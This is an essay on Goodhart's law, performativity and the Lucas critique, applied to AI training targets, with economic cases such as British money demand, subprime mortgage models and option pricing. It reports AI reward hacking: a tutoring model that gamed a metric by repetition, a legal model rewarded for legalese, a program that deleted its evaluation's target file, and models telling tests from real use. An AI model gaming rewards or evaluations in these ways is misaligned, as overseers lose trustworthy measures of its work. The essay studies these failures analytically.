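# Can a reference standard stay valid once AI training is aimed at it?

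## What would it mean for a standard to stay valid while something is optimized against it?

A reference standard is whatever people take as the correct answer when they score something else. In artificial intelligence, the usual standards are bodies of human writing, human judges' verdicts, test sets with known answers, and programs that check proofs or run code. People came to trust most of these before anyone trained an AI system to score well on them. Training changes the situation because it searches through a very large number of attempts for whatever the standard marks as correct. Economists and social scientists met the same difficulty earlier. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The study of performativity deals with predictions and measures that change what they describe.

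### The tutoring study

In a small experiment that illustrates much of the problem, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (*The learner who does not learn*, October 2026) built a metric of good tutoring and then trained a language model to score well on it.

The metric scores lesson plans. An AI tutor reads an 80-to-120-word description of a learner and designs five learning activities. In each activity, it picks one of four options for each of five features: how complex the content is, what mental task the learner does, how much support the tutor gives, how the learner engages, and how the activity approaches the subject. The authors used learning theory to give each of these options a mark between −1 and +1 for each kind of learner, and they froze the tables of marks before scoring any output. A plan's score is the unweighted average of the marks for its 25 choices.

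They ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 2,000 learner descriptions and picked out the 30 plans with the lowest scores. Gemini's weights are closed, so they retrained an open model, Qwen3-32B, which had scored almost the same on those 30 cases (0.059 against 0.051). They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 589 examples in which every choice was the one with the highest mark. Thirty-one trained educators rated plans from before and after the retraining on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which ones had changed. On the 30 cases, the metric rose from +0.05 to +0.42, but the educators' average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03. The average rating for eight unchanged control plans stayed about the same, at 4.39 before and 4.51 after.

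The reason is arithmetic. Write *c* for the learner's situation, *x(a,d)* for the option chosen on matter *d* in activity *a*, and *s* for the mark. Then

score = (1/25) × the sum, over all five activities and all five matters, of *s(x(a,d), c)*

The situation *c* is the same in every activity, and no term links one activity to another, so the best option for the first activity is also the best for the other four. The top-scoring plan is therefore one activity repeated five times. For a learner at the skill-building stage who has to remember and understand some material, the study's tables give "iterative practice" 0.75 and "representation building" 0.25. Five rounds of practice score 0.75 on this criterion. Many teachers would prefer one round of representation building followed by four of practice, but that plan scores 0.65.

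The retrained model repeated itself in this way in every case, including 200 learners it had not seen in training. It chose iterative practice as the mental task for all 200. Its adaptivity score for that choice fell from 0.24 to 0.04, while its overall average rose from 0.30 to 0.42, so the metric went up even as the model stopped adapting on one of the components measured. The educators noticed the repetition. Between 19 and 25 percent of their comments on the weakest aspect of the retrained plans were about monotony, against at most 3 percent for the original plans. An attempted repair, which rescored the plans as if the learner made progress from one activity to the next, shrank the retrained plans' lead on the metric from 0.37 to 0.07 but did not reverse it.

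Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that "measurement validity does not imply optimization validity". People validate a measure on existing behavior. Optimization then pushes behavior toward whatever scores highest on the measure, which may be unlike anything they examined during validation.

That conclusion is probably right, but the headline numbers make the study's evidence for it look stronger than it is. The metric did not track the educators' ratings even before training. The correlation was −0.15, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the 30 lowest-scoring plans got about the same ratings as the 8 highest. A relationship would have been hard to detect, because 90 percent of those early ratings were a 4 or a 5, but nobody showed that the metric had ever measured what educators value. The retrained model also copied 748 of its 750 explanations almost word for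 word from a stock list, which may account for some of the fall in ratings. And because the researchers worked out the ideal answers themselves and trained the model to imitate them, the study shows where the metric's maximum lies but does not show that a search would find it.

A second case from the same month includes the search. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained on a reward for surface features such as citations and legalese. Over roughly 15,000 reward calculations, that reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while a separate measure of what the researchers wanted stayed near zero.

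### Goal, validity, pressure and gaming

The goal is what the people using a standard care about, such as whether learners learn. It need not be coherent. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) gives the example of a committee whose members want incompatible things. No metric can track the committee's goal because the members don't share one.

Validity is the degree to which differences in a score reflect differences in the goal, in a stated range of conditions. The term comes from psychology, where Cronbach and Meehl wrote in 1955 that a test needs "construct validation" whenever people read it as a measure of a quality they cannot measure directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) uses their account to distinguish AI benchmarks from rulers and scales. The range of conditions matters too. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that a benchmark's limits depend on the strength of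 the inferences people draw from it. A score can support the modest claim that a model will do well on similar questions without supporting the more ambitious claim that further training on the score will give a better model, which people rarely check. Many benchmarks lack support even for modest claims. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) found that only 53.4 percent of the benchmarks it reviewed came with any justification of their validity.

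Optimization pressure is the amount of search or training aimed at raising a score. A common measure of it for language models is the KL divergence, which tracks how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started.

Gaming means raising the score without a matching gain in the goal, whether or not anyone intends it. Both the tutoring model and the legal model gamed their metrics in this sense, the tutoring model with no plan to do so. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites a stricter formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which reward hacking requires the true objective to get worse. The tutoring model meets that definition if the educators' ratings represent the true objective, but the legal model does not, because its true reward stayed flat.

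Even an imperfect standard stays valid under optimization if, among the outputs that the optimization produces, those that score higher still meet the goal better. Testing on new examples doesn't settle whether this holds. Lambert (2025) explains why in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by contrasting overfitting with over-optimization. A model that overfits has memorized its training examples and does badly on new ones, whereas a model that over-optimizes scores better on new examples too, but the score never quite matched the goal. The tutoring model's gain and its repetition both carried over to 200 unseen learners.

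### Where standards enter the training of a language model

Developers begin training by collecting an immense number of text examples from across the internet, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. The model predicts each next word or word fragment, and the training procedure compares the prediction with what the human author wrote and adjusts the model's internal weights to do better. The reference standard here is the text itself, and the result is called a base model. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, deadlines for an internet gambling law and facts about the calendar. This is a plausible continuation of a web page, but nothing at this stage scores the text for being helpful or true.

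Developers next fine-tune the base model on question-and-answer examples so that it replies to questions. They then collect raters' preferences between alternative answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It uses raters' preferences as a proxy for what users want, and the reward model as a proxy for the raters. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective". For mathematics and code, developers can replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer, which removes one proxy.

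Pretraining and reward training use their standards differently. A base model that matched its training text perfectly would produce ordinary and unusual writing in the same proportions as people do. Reward training pushes a model toward whatever scores highest, so a rare mistake in the standard can matter more than all the cases it gets right.

### Outside origin and independence

People often trust a standard because it came from outside the system it scores, as when a text was written before the model existed or the examiners have never met the candidate. This confuses two properties, outside origin and independence. A standard has outside origin if people produced it before the optimization now aimed at it, or without regard to that optimization. It is independent if the system being scored cannot now change the standard or the data behind it.

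A standard can originate outside a system and still be changed by it. Police records are older than any software that predicts crime, but suppose a police force sends more patrols to the areas that the software flags. Officers find more crime there because more of them are looking, and the software then trains on their reports, which strengthens its original prediction. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, takes this case from the writer O'Neil. The practice of keeping records and the early entries came from outside the software, but its predictions now affect what the records contain. Manheim also mentions a more direct example, a program that passed its evaluation by deleting the file containing the target output. That file existed before the program began looking for a solution, but the program had access to it.

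A standard can also be independent without having an outside origin. For example, an examiner could write a test with one particular model in mind and keep it secret.

Independence is the more useful of the two properties, but it is not enough to keep a standard valid. The tutoring metric was independent, since its tables were frozen and the model could not change them.

### Three routes to failure

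The tutoring model was an example of selection, in which the standard stays fixed and search finds the cases where it errs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical toy example. A model can give three answers to a question, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes true acceptability with an irrelevant feature that the rare answer has, so the rare answer earns the highest reward. The reward would look sound if checked on ordinary output, because it ranks the two common answers correctly and the third rarely appears. Training then multiplies each answer's probability by exp(*r*/λ) and rescales, where *r* is the reward and a smaller λ means harder optimization. As λ shrinks toward zero, nearly all the probability moves to the rare answer, and average acceptability falls from about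 0.74 toward 0.4.

Strategic response occurs when people or systems that know the standard change their behavior to suit it. Manheim imagines a classroom where students near the front get better grades. If the teacher announces that part of the grade will depend on seat position, the grades become a worse measure of learning. AI systems may be starting to do something comparable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and find loopholes in evaluations. It is debatable how strategic this behavior is, but it damages the test either way.

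Influence occurs when the optimized system changes the standard, the judges or the goal itself, as happened with the police records and the deleted file. A chatbot that gradually altered what its raters liked would be another example, even if every rating were sincere.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* treats wordiness, flattery and tampering with the evaluator as different strategies for exploiting a single gap between proxy and true objective. That description is fair, but it is less helpful for choosing a remedy. For example, write-protecting a file stops a program from deleting it but does not reduce wordiness.

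### Manheim and Garrabrant's four effects

The best-known classification of these failures divides them into four types (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial), which correspond roughly to the three routes. Garrabrant introduced it in the essay *Goodhart Taxonomy*, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) developed it more formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Much later writing uses these four names, though Mateusz proposes another scheme in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*.

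Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise. If a metric equals the goal plus random error, selecting the highest scores partly selects for lucky errors, so the goal falls short of what the score suggests. For example, height helps in basketball, but the tallest person is unlikely to be the best player. This is a selection effect, but a mild one. If the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, each extra point of score brings half a point of the goal on average, however high the score. The score overstates progress toward the goal but remains a guide to it. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* therefore argues that this isn't Goodhart's law at all, as the measure is no worse at the top than it was before. The objection seems sound. A standard with only this defect has stayed valid in the sense that matters for training.

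In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between a measure and its goal breaks down at extreme values. Garrabrant's example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, who needed leg braces to walk. Selection on the tutoring metric fits this pattern closely. The untrained Qwen model produced no fully repetitive plans, so its ordinary output never entered the metric's highest-scoring region. Manheim's *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* groups the regressional and extremal effects together as "over-optimization mistakes".

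Causal Goodhart is hard to place under a single route. It arises when someone acts to raise a metric and the action breaks the link between the metric and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a planner who uses a model of wind speed to place windmills, and puts up so many that they slow the wind. This is influence, as is a teacher altering test scores. But Garrabrant also includes a person who notices that tall people are good at basketball and takes up the game in order to grow. This person has mistaken a correlation for a cause, but has not changed any standard, judge or goal. The closest route is selection, since practice raises the score in a way that the standard wrongly credits, though the match is poor. Garrabrant's test for causal cases is whether the problem disappears when one picks existing cases with high scores instead of producing them.

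Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with goals of its own, such as the aspiring player who lies about height. It corresponds to strategic response, but students who move to the front row for a better grade are not anyone's adversaries, and the term "adversarial" identifies who causes the failure, not how it happens. Manheim and Garrabrant write that other agents can produce any of the earlier effects. Manheim later went further, replying to the critic of the taxonomy that all failures among several agents are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. Their standard example is the bounty on dead cobras that British authorities supposedly offered in colonial India. In the story, people bred cobras to collect the bounty, which was a strategic response, and there were more cobras at the end than before, which makes it a case of influence as well.

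## Why do past regularities fail when policy relies on them, and how often?

Economists at the Bank of England had built equations to predict how much money people would hold, but the equations stopped working in the early 1970s. Charles Goodhart, who worked at the Bank, drew the general lesson in 1975, and it became known as Goodhart's law. Goodhart (2006) still worded it as a warning about putting pressure on a regularity "for control purposes".

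### The British money equations

A central bank that wants to control the money supply needs to know how much money people will choose to hold. Bank of England economists estimated this with equations based on real income, the price level and interest rates. In March 1972 one of these economists, L. D. D. Price, judged the equations accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy", although they had already begun to fail.

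In September 1971 the Bank had introduced a reform called Competition and Credit Control. Until then, the big high-street banks had all paid the same rate on deposits, two percentage points below the Bank's own rate, and official ceilings had limited their lending. The reform ended both arrangements. The banks began to bid for large deposits and to issue certificates of deposit, which are tradable receipts for interest-bearing deposits.

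Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974), fitted the equations to data from the end of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to predict the next ten quarters. For M3, a broad measure of money that includes time deposits, the prediction was too low in nine of the ten quarters. In eight of them the error was more than twice the equation's standard error, which should happen about one time in twenty. For M1, a narrower measure without time deposits, only two errors were that large. Over the whole period M1 grew by about 20 percent, M3 by about 75 percent, and companies' holdings of broad money by about 100 percent.

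This pattern is good evidence that the reform was responsible, because the equations failed worst for the kinds of money that banks had begun to compete for. At times, market rates on large deposits rose above what the most creditworthy companies paid to borrow, so some companies borrowed from banks just to deposit the money again. This raised M3 without any change in the income or prices that the equation used to explain it. Hacche tried to repair the M3 equation by adding the interest rate on certificates of deposit from 1971 onward. This helped, but the estimated long-run effect of income on money holdings roughly doubled, so the missing interest rate did not fully explain the failure.

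On Hacche's account, a banking reform broke the equations, and it would presumably have done so even if nobody had used them to set policy. The case therefore fits the wording of Goodhart's law less well than one might expect, since the phrase "for control purposes" suggests that the equations broke because the Bank used them to guide policy. The case does show that the regularity depended on the rules in force when the Bank collected its data.

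### Lucas's argument

The American economist Robert Lucas gave a general reason to expect such failures. As Lucas explained in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), economists who advised governments usually described the economy with an equation of this form:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here *y* is the state of the economy, such as prices and employment, *x* is whatever the government sets, such as tax rates, and ε stands for random shocks. The numbers in θ describe how people behave, for example how much of an extra dollar households spend. Economists estimated θ from past data. To evaluate a policy, they put the planned values of *x* into the equation and calculated the resulting *y*. This works only if θ is policy-invariant, meaning it stays the same when the policy changes.

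Lucas argued that the parameters of an economic model, θ, generally won't stay fixed when policy changes. These parameters summarize decisions by households and firms. Those decisions depend on what people expect, and their expectations depend on how the government usually sets policy. If the government changes its policy and people notice, they will make different decisions, and θ will change too. Lucas therefore replaced the fixed θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the rule the government follows.

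His simplest example concerns consumer spending. On a theory that Lucas took from Milton Friedman, households base their spending on permanent income, the steady yearly amount that is worth as much as all the income they expect:

permanent income = (1 − β) × (this year's income + β × next year's expected income + β² × the following year's + …)

The discount factor β measures how much households value money that arrives a year later compared with money now. If β = 0.95 and a household spends exactly its permanent income, a one-off payment of 100 raises its permanent income, and so its spending, by 0.05 × 100 = 5. A lasting raise of 100 a year adds 100 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 2,000 to the sum in the brackets, so permanent income and spending rise by 0.05 × 2,000 = 100.

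Now suppose an economist studies this household without knowing any of this. Some of its past income changes lasted and others didn't, so the household expects about a fifth of any unexplained change to persist. When its income rises by 100 without explanation, it expects 20 more in each later year and increases its spending by 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 20 = 24. The economist correctly finds that the household spends 24 of each extra 100 in the first year. The government then announces either a one-off payment of 100 or a permanent raise of 100 a year. The economist's rule predicts 24 of extra first-year spending in both cases, but the household spends 5 if the payment is one-off and 100 if the raise is permanent.

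With the permanent raise, the rule's prediction eventually catches up. Lucas showed that with other policies, such as a supplement that grows every year, the error never disappears. The household is responding to the policy rather than gaming anything, and it may never have heard of the equation.

The errors can be large. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of a US tax credit for companies that bought equipment, assuming that companies expected any change in it to be permanent. But governments use such credits to fight recessions, and a company that expects the credit to end has a reason to buy now. Using a simplified model, Lucas calculated that a credit typically off for five years and then on for one would have about 4.5 times the effect of a permanent one when it came on. More realistic delays in investment would probably make the ratio somewhat smaller.

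The highest-stakes example was the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be lower when inflation is higher. In Lucas's version, firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each firm mistakes part of the general rise for a rise in the price of its own goods. While average inflation stays the same, the data show a stable trade-off between inflation and output. If the government raises average inflation to exploit the trade-off, firms come to expect the higher rate, and the extra output disappears.

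Lucas did not dispute that the models of his day forecast well. He pointed out that forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and adjusted the constants whenever recent predictions had missed in one direction. If the parameters θ drift, these adjustments can keep next quarter's forecast accurate while long-run predictions are worthless. When θ takes a small random step each period, as in the case Lucas considered, short-term forecast errors can be small even though the variance of long-run predictions is infinite. Good forecasting is therefore no evidence that a model can predict what would happen under a different policy. Similarly, a reward model's accuracy in predicting raters' preferences on ordinary answers is no evidence that it will stay accurate once training uses it to change those answers.

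Lucas proposed estimating how θ depends on the policy rule. He thought this was feasible only for rules that people know and understand. If a government makes unannounced decisions that follow no pattern, economists cannot work out what people will expect, and Lucas doubted that any model could predict the results.

### Does it matter in practice?

The argument proves that θ can change with policy, but not by how much. In the early 1980s, some economists held that a model built up from people's underlying choices would be stable by construction, while others held that only data could show which equations were stable.

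Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard named this property super exogeneity in 1983. Suppose an equation predicts spending from interest rates. Interest rates are super exogenous for that equation if economists can estimate its coefficients without also modeling how the central bank sets rates, and if those coefficients stay the same when the central bank starts setting rates differently. To test this, economists look for a period in which the equation for interest rates clearly changed and check whether the equation for spending changed as well. If the spending equation didn't change, it held under that intervention but might still fail under a bigger one.

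The early results went against Lucas. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found "virtually no evidence" of empirical support for the critique. They also gave British money demand, the subject of Goodhart's original case, as an example where super exogeneity tests refuted the critique. This need not contradict Hacche, whose results show how much depends on the definition of money and on which interest rates an equation includes.

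Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, compared two kinds of model on US data from 1966 to 1997. Backward-looking models predict inflation and output from past values, with no explicit role for expectations. In forward-looking models, the kind Lucas's argument encouraged, firms and households anticipate policy. Estrella and Fuhrer split the data at dates when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was known to have changed its procedures or chairman, and tested whether the models' coefficients differed before and after.

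The backward-looking model passed every time, with p-values (the probability of differences at least this large if nothing had really changed) from 0.19 to 0.66. The simplest forward-looking model failed, with p-values below one in ten million. A more flexible version also failed, with p-values between 0.0015 and 0.049.

This is weaker evidence against Lucas than it looks. The simplest forward-looking model fitted the data very badly from the start. Before late 1979, its predictions of inflation had a correlation of −0.75 with actual inflation. People may well look ahead even if this particular theory of how they do it is wrong. And when Estrella and Fuhrer estimated the date of the break from the data, the backward-looking model also failed (p = 0.019), though by a much smaller margin. The study does undermine the idea that a model is safe to use for policy because its designers derived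 it from people's choices.

Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, simulated economies in which Lucas was right by construction. People looked ahead and knew the central bank's rule, which changed halfway through 240 quarters of data. The changes resembled those that other researchers had estimated for the Federal Reserve. Rudebusch then fitted a backward-looking model to the simulated data and ran the Chow test, a standard test for a change in coefficients. Across 18 combinations of economy, policy change and equation, the test detected the change in a median of 6 percent of samples, barely above its 5 percent false alarm rate when nothing has changed. The highest figure was 15.8 percent, but it rose to 45 percent when Rudebusch made spending more than twice as sensitive to interest rates.

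Rudebusch took these numbers to mean that the coefficients hardly moved, so economists could go on using backward-looking models for familiar kinds of policy, though he added that such models might not suit policies outside past experience. Another possible explanation is that the test has little power, meaning a low chance of detecting a change that really happened. Rudebusch thought this unlikely, because similar tests do find changes in the Federal Reserve's own behavior and in several forward-looking models.

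Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, blamed the tests. The Chow test assumes that an equation's random errors are equally large before and after the change. In their simulations, the central bank begins to respond strongly to inflation, which stabilizes the economy and cuts the typical error in the output and inflation equations by more than half. The Chow test then detected the change in only 3 percent of samples for the output equation and 9 percent for the inflation equation. Correcting for the unequal errors raised those figures to 17 and 45 percent. On actual US data from 1960 to 2005, the uncorrected test found no change in either equation, while a corrected test found changes in both.

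Much of the disagreement is about how strongly the Federal Reserve responded to inflation before 1979. Some estimates imply that it raised interest rates by less than the rise in inflation. Rudebusch adjusted those estimates upward because such a weak response makes the simulated economy unstable, which his method could not handle. Lubik and Surico kept the weak response, and the switch from a weak to a strong response transforms their simulated economy. When they simulated a change from one strong response to another, even the corrected test detected the change in only 16 percent of samples for output and 23 percent for inflation.

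Lubik and Surico seem to have the stronger argument about the tests. A test that misses a real change five times out of six, as even their corrected test did for output, can't show that an equation is stable, so the early lack of evidence for Lucas is only weak evidence against him. But Lubik and Surico don't show that economists made serious mistakes by using backward-looking models for ordinary decisions, since a detectable change in coefficients can still be too small to matter for the decision.

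### Modest interventions

*Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) calls an intervention modest if it doesn't significantly change people's beliefs about the policy regime they live under. An old model should then remain a good guide, because people have no reason to change how they make decisions. To check whether an intervention is modest, Leeper and Zha divide the effect that the old model predicts by the usual size of such effects. If the result is close to two or higher, people may conclude that the regime has changed.

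Leeper and Zha illustrated this with a central bank that switches at random between slow money growth (about 3 percent a year) and fast growth (about 13 percent). People see how fast money grows and have to infer which regime they are in. They compared two monetary expansions of the same total size, both made during the slow regime. One raised money growth by two-thirds of a standard deviation every month for four years. The other raised it by eight standard deviations a month for four months.

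The old model became far less reliable under the small, persistent expansion than under the short, violent one. After four years of the persistent expansion, people put the probability of the slow regime at 0.04, down from 0.98. Their changed expectations lowered output by nearly 4 percent, which roughly cancelled the boost that the old model predicted. Under the violent expansion, people quickly decided that the regime had changed, then quickly decided that it hadn't. The old model was unreliable for the first few months, but after four years the effect of expectations on output was only about a twentieth as large as in the persistent case.

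The result depends on how much the regimes differ. With regimes averaging 6.4 and 9.4 percent money growth instead, based loosely on US history, neither expansion had much effect through expectations. The warning statistic can also raise false alarms. It was high for prices under the short expansion, even though expectations barely mattered there after four years. Leeper and Zha nevertheless judged that many options the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest but can still affect the economy enough to matter.

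### Mortgage lenders

*The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) describes a clearer example of a regularity that failed because people had a reason to undermine it. The paper studies subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit records. Investors and regulators judged these loans with statistical models that predicted default from reported facts, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. A lender can also learn things that never appear in the data, such as whether an applicant's job is insecure.

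A lender that keeps a loan loses money if the borrower defaults, so it has a reason to look beyond the reported facts about the borrower. A lender that securitizes the loan, selling it to investors as part of a bundle, passes most of that loss to them. The price it gets depends on the reported facts, so it gains little from investigating anything else. Rajan, Seru and Vig conclude that default models "are subject to a Lucas critique".

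A hypothetical example shows how this can break a model even when all the data are accurate. Take 100 applicants with identical credit scores, of whom 20 have an insecure job. Those 20 default 30 percent of the time, and the other 80 default 5 percent of the time. A careful lender interviews everyone and turns away 15 of the 20. Of the 85 loans it makes, about 5.5 default, or 6.5 percent, so a model fitted to these loans predicts a 6.5 percent default rate for that credit score. A lender that plans to sell its loans skips the interviews and lends to all 100, of whom 10 default. The model's prediction is now too low by about a third.

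Rajan and colleagues looked for this in data on securitized subprime loans issued between 1997 and 2006, a period in which securitization grew. As it grew, the interest rates lenders set depended more and more on the reported facts, as one would expect if lenders were paying less attention to everything else. The researchers then fitted a default model to loans from the period of low securitization and applied it to loans from the period of high securitization. The model predicted too few defaults, and its errors were concentrated among borrowers with little documentation, low credit scores and loans that were large relative to the value of the house. Unreported information matters most for these borrowers.

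The pattern of errors would not be conclusive on its own, because the same borrowers are also the most vulnerable when house prices fall. Falling house prices are a weaker explanation for the change in how lenders set interest rates, because lenders set the rates when they made the loans, before anyone defaulted.

Differences in incentives help explain why the critique was easier to detect among subprime lenders than among the households in the macroeconomic studies. A household has little to gain from working out exactly how the Federal Reserve's rule has changed, and may adjust slowly or not at all. A subprime lender knew which facts investors looked at and could profit on every loan by neglecting the rest. Goodhart later worked with Christopher Hennessy on a formal model of people who manipulate the data used to make a prediction. Reward training is closer to the lender's situation than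 to the household's, because every update favors whatever the score counts and nothing in the process protects what the score leaves out.

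## What happens when a prediction changes the thing it predicts?

A prediction can fail because people hear it and act on it, even when nobody tries to exploit it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern used this to argue against economic forecasting in general. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* that many economists of the 1920s hoped to chart the course of the economy with new statistical methods, and that Morgenstern thought they were bound to fail. He argued that a forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity of its own, which would change the outcome. Forecasts of natural events don't have this problem, because predicting a storm does not change it.

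A prediction can help make itself true or false. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A navigation service that predicts light traffic on a road sends drivers there and fills it up.

### Can a published forecast come true?

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that Morgenstern's conclusion was too strong, because a forecast can allow for its own effect. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't influence events, from public ones, which may. Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters toward the leading candidate or the underdog.

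Let ŷ be the published forecast, as a number between 0 and 1, and let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes it. The forecast comes true if ŷ = R(ŷ). Suppose that ŷ is a candidate's predicted share of the vote and that

R(ŷ) = 0.2 + 0.5ŷ

Some voters like to back a winner, so each extra point in the forecast wins the candidate half a point. A forecast of 30 percent produces a result of 35 percent, and a forecast of 50 percent produces 45 percent, but a forecast of 40 percent turns out to be correct.

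Such a forecast exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. If we plot R as a curve inside a square, the diagonal marks the points where forecast and outcome are equal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal at ŷ = 0, because the outcome can't be below 0, and ends on or below it at ŷ = 1, because the outcome can't be above 1. Since the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

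If R jumps, there may be no such forecast. For example, a candidate's supporters might stay at home when they think the election is won. If any forecast below 50 percent leads to a result of 70 percent, and all other forecasts lead to 30 percent, every forecast is wrong.

Even when R is continuous, the theorem doesn't guarantee that repeated correction will find a forecast that comes true. If R(ŷ) = 1 − ŷ, a forecast of 0.5 comes true, but a forecaster who starts at 0.2 and publishes each result as the next forecast will alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. There may also be several forecasts that would come true. With R(ŷ) = 3ŷ² − 2ŷ³, forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 would each come true if published, so the forecaster is in effect choosing the result. A perfect record would therefore be weak evidence that this forecaster understood the voters.

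Economists took up the idea that people's expectations should match the outcomes, and it became part of the background to the Lucas critique. Sociologists were more interested in how economic theories affect actual markets.

### MacKenzie's kinds of performativity

The philosopher J. L. Austin coined the word "performative" for utterances that do something instead of describing something, such as "I do" at a wedding. The French sociologist Michel Callon applied it to economics. *Is Economics Performative?* (Mackenzie, 2006) presents this as the claim that economics "does things" and doesn't just describe a reality it leaves unaffected.

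*An Engine, Not a Camera* (MacKenzie, 2006) distinguishes several senses in which economics can be performative. Generic performativity means only that people such as traders or regulators use a piece of economics. Effective performativity means that using it changes what happens. The change is called Barnesian performativity, after the sociologist Barry Barnes, if it makes the economy more like the theory, and counterperformativity if it makes the economy less like the theory.

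Generic performativity is easy to establish, because it only requires finding people who use the theory. The other claims are causal, so establishing them requires some idea of what would have happened if nobody had used the theory.

### Option prices before and after 1987

MacKenzie's main case is option pricing. An option is a right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a price fixed in advance. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost, and Robert Merton extended the theory. The formula uses the current share price, the option's terms, the interest rate and the share's volatility, or how much its price tends to move. The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened the same year, and over time its prices came to fit the formula well.

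In *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory*, MacKenzie and Millo (2003) argue that the option-pricing formula succeeded because its use made the market more like the theory, not because it described an existing pattern. On this account the formula was Barnesian. Traders used it to look for options that were too cheap or too expensive, and their trades moved prices toward the formula's. Markets also changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate. For example, the theory assumes that trading costs nothing, and a bank that uses it can lower its trading costs by setting the risks of its many options against each other and hedging only what is left over.

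The same theory also led to portfolio insurance, a way for a fund to limit its losses without buying an option. The fund calculated how the value of an option to sell at a preset price would change, and copied those changes by selling stock-index futures, contracts that pay the seller when the market falls. This meant selling more futures as prices fell. Suppose a fund has shares worth 100 and wants a year's protection against a fall below 90. With volatility of 20 percent a year and no interest, the fund would use the formula to hedge 27 percent of its shares at 100, 46 percent if they quickly dropped to 90, and 69 percent if they quickly dropped to 80.

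One fund can do this safely because, as the theory assumes, its sales are too small to move the market. When many funds do it, their sales push prices down further, which requires them to sell more. On October 19, 1987, US share prices fell by more than a fifth in a day, which the theory treats as practically impossible. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* uses this crash as its prime example of a model whose use undermines its assumptions. Portfolio insurance probably made the crash worse, but by how much is unclear. Since then, options that pay out in a steep fall have generally cost more than the original formula implies when the same volatility is used for all options on the same shares.

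Brisset (2017), in *On Performativity*, argues instead that the model never became self-fulfilling, and that the crash proves the financial world never fit the theory behind the model.

The two sides seem to be talking partly about different prices. The theory derives option prices from an assumption about how share prices move. Traders who rely on the formula can bring option prices into line with it, but this doesn't make share prices move as smoothly as the theory assumes. Brisset is probably right that share prices never moved that smoothly, but MacKenzie and Millo can still be right about option prices. If they are, anyone who tested the theory before the crash by comparing its option prices with the market's would have found good agreement, partly because traders were using the formula.

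### What publication does to stock-market predictors

The history of one exchange can't show what would have happened without the formula. A better test would follow many predictions, each made public on a known date. McLean and Pontiff (2016) ran such a test in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, using 97 facts about companies, such as size or recent returns, that academic studies had used to predict which stocks would do better than others. For each predictor, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of stocks predicted to do best and betting against the fifth predicted to do worst.

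Over the periods the original studies covered, these portfolios earned an average of 0.582 percent a month. McLean and Pontiff estimate that returns were 0.150 percentage points (26 percent) below that average in the years between the end of a study's data and its publication, and 0.337 points (58 percent) below it after publication.

Publication can't explain the first drop, of 26 percent. Researchers test many possible predictors, and some work in the original data by luck, which doesn't carry over to new data. This is the regressional effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification. Some traders will have read early drafts, so luck explains at most the 26 percent. McLean and Pontiff therefore attribute at least the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned about the predictor from the published paper and traded on it, which moved prices and left less profit.

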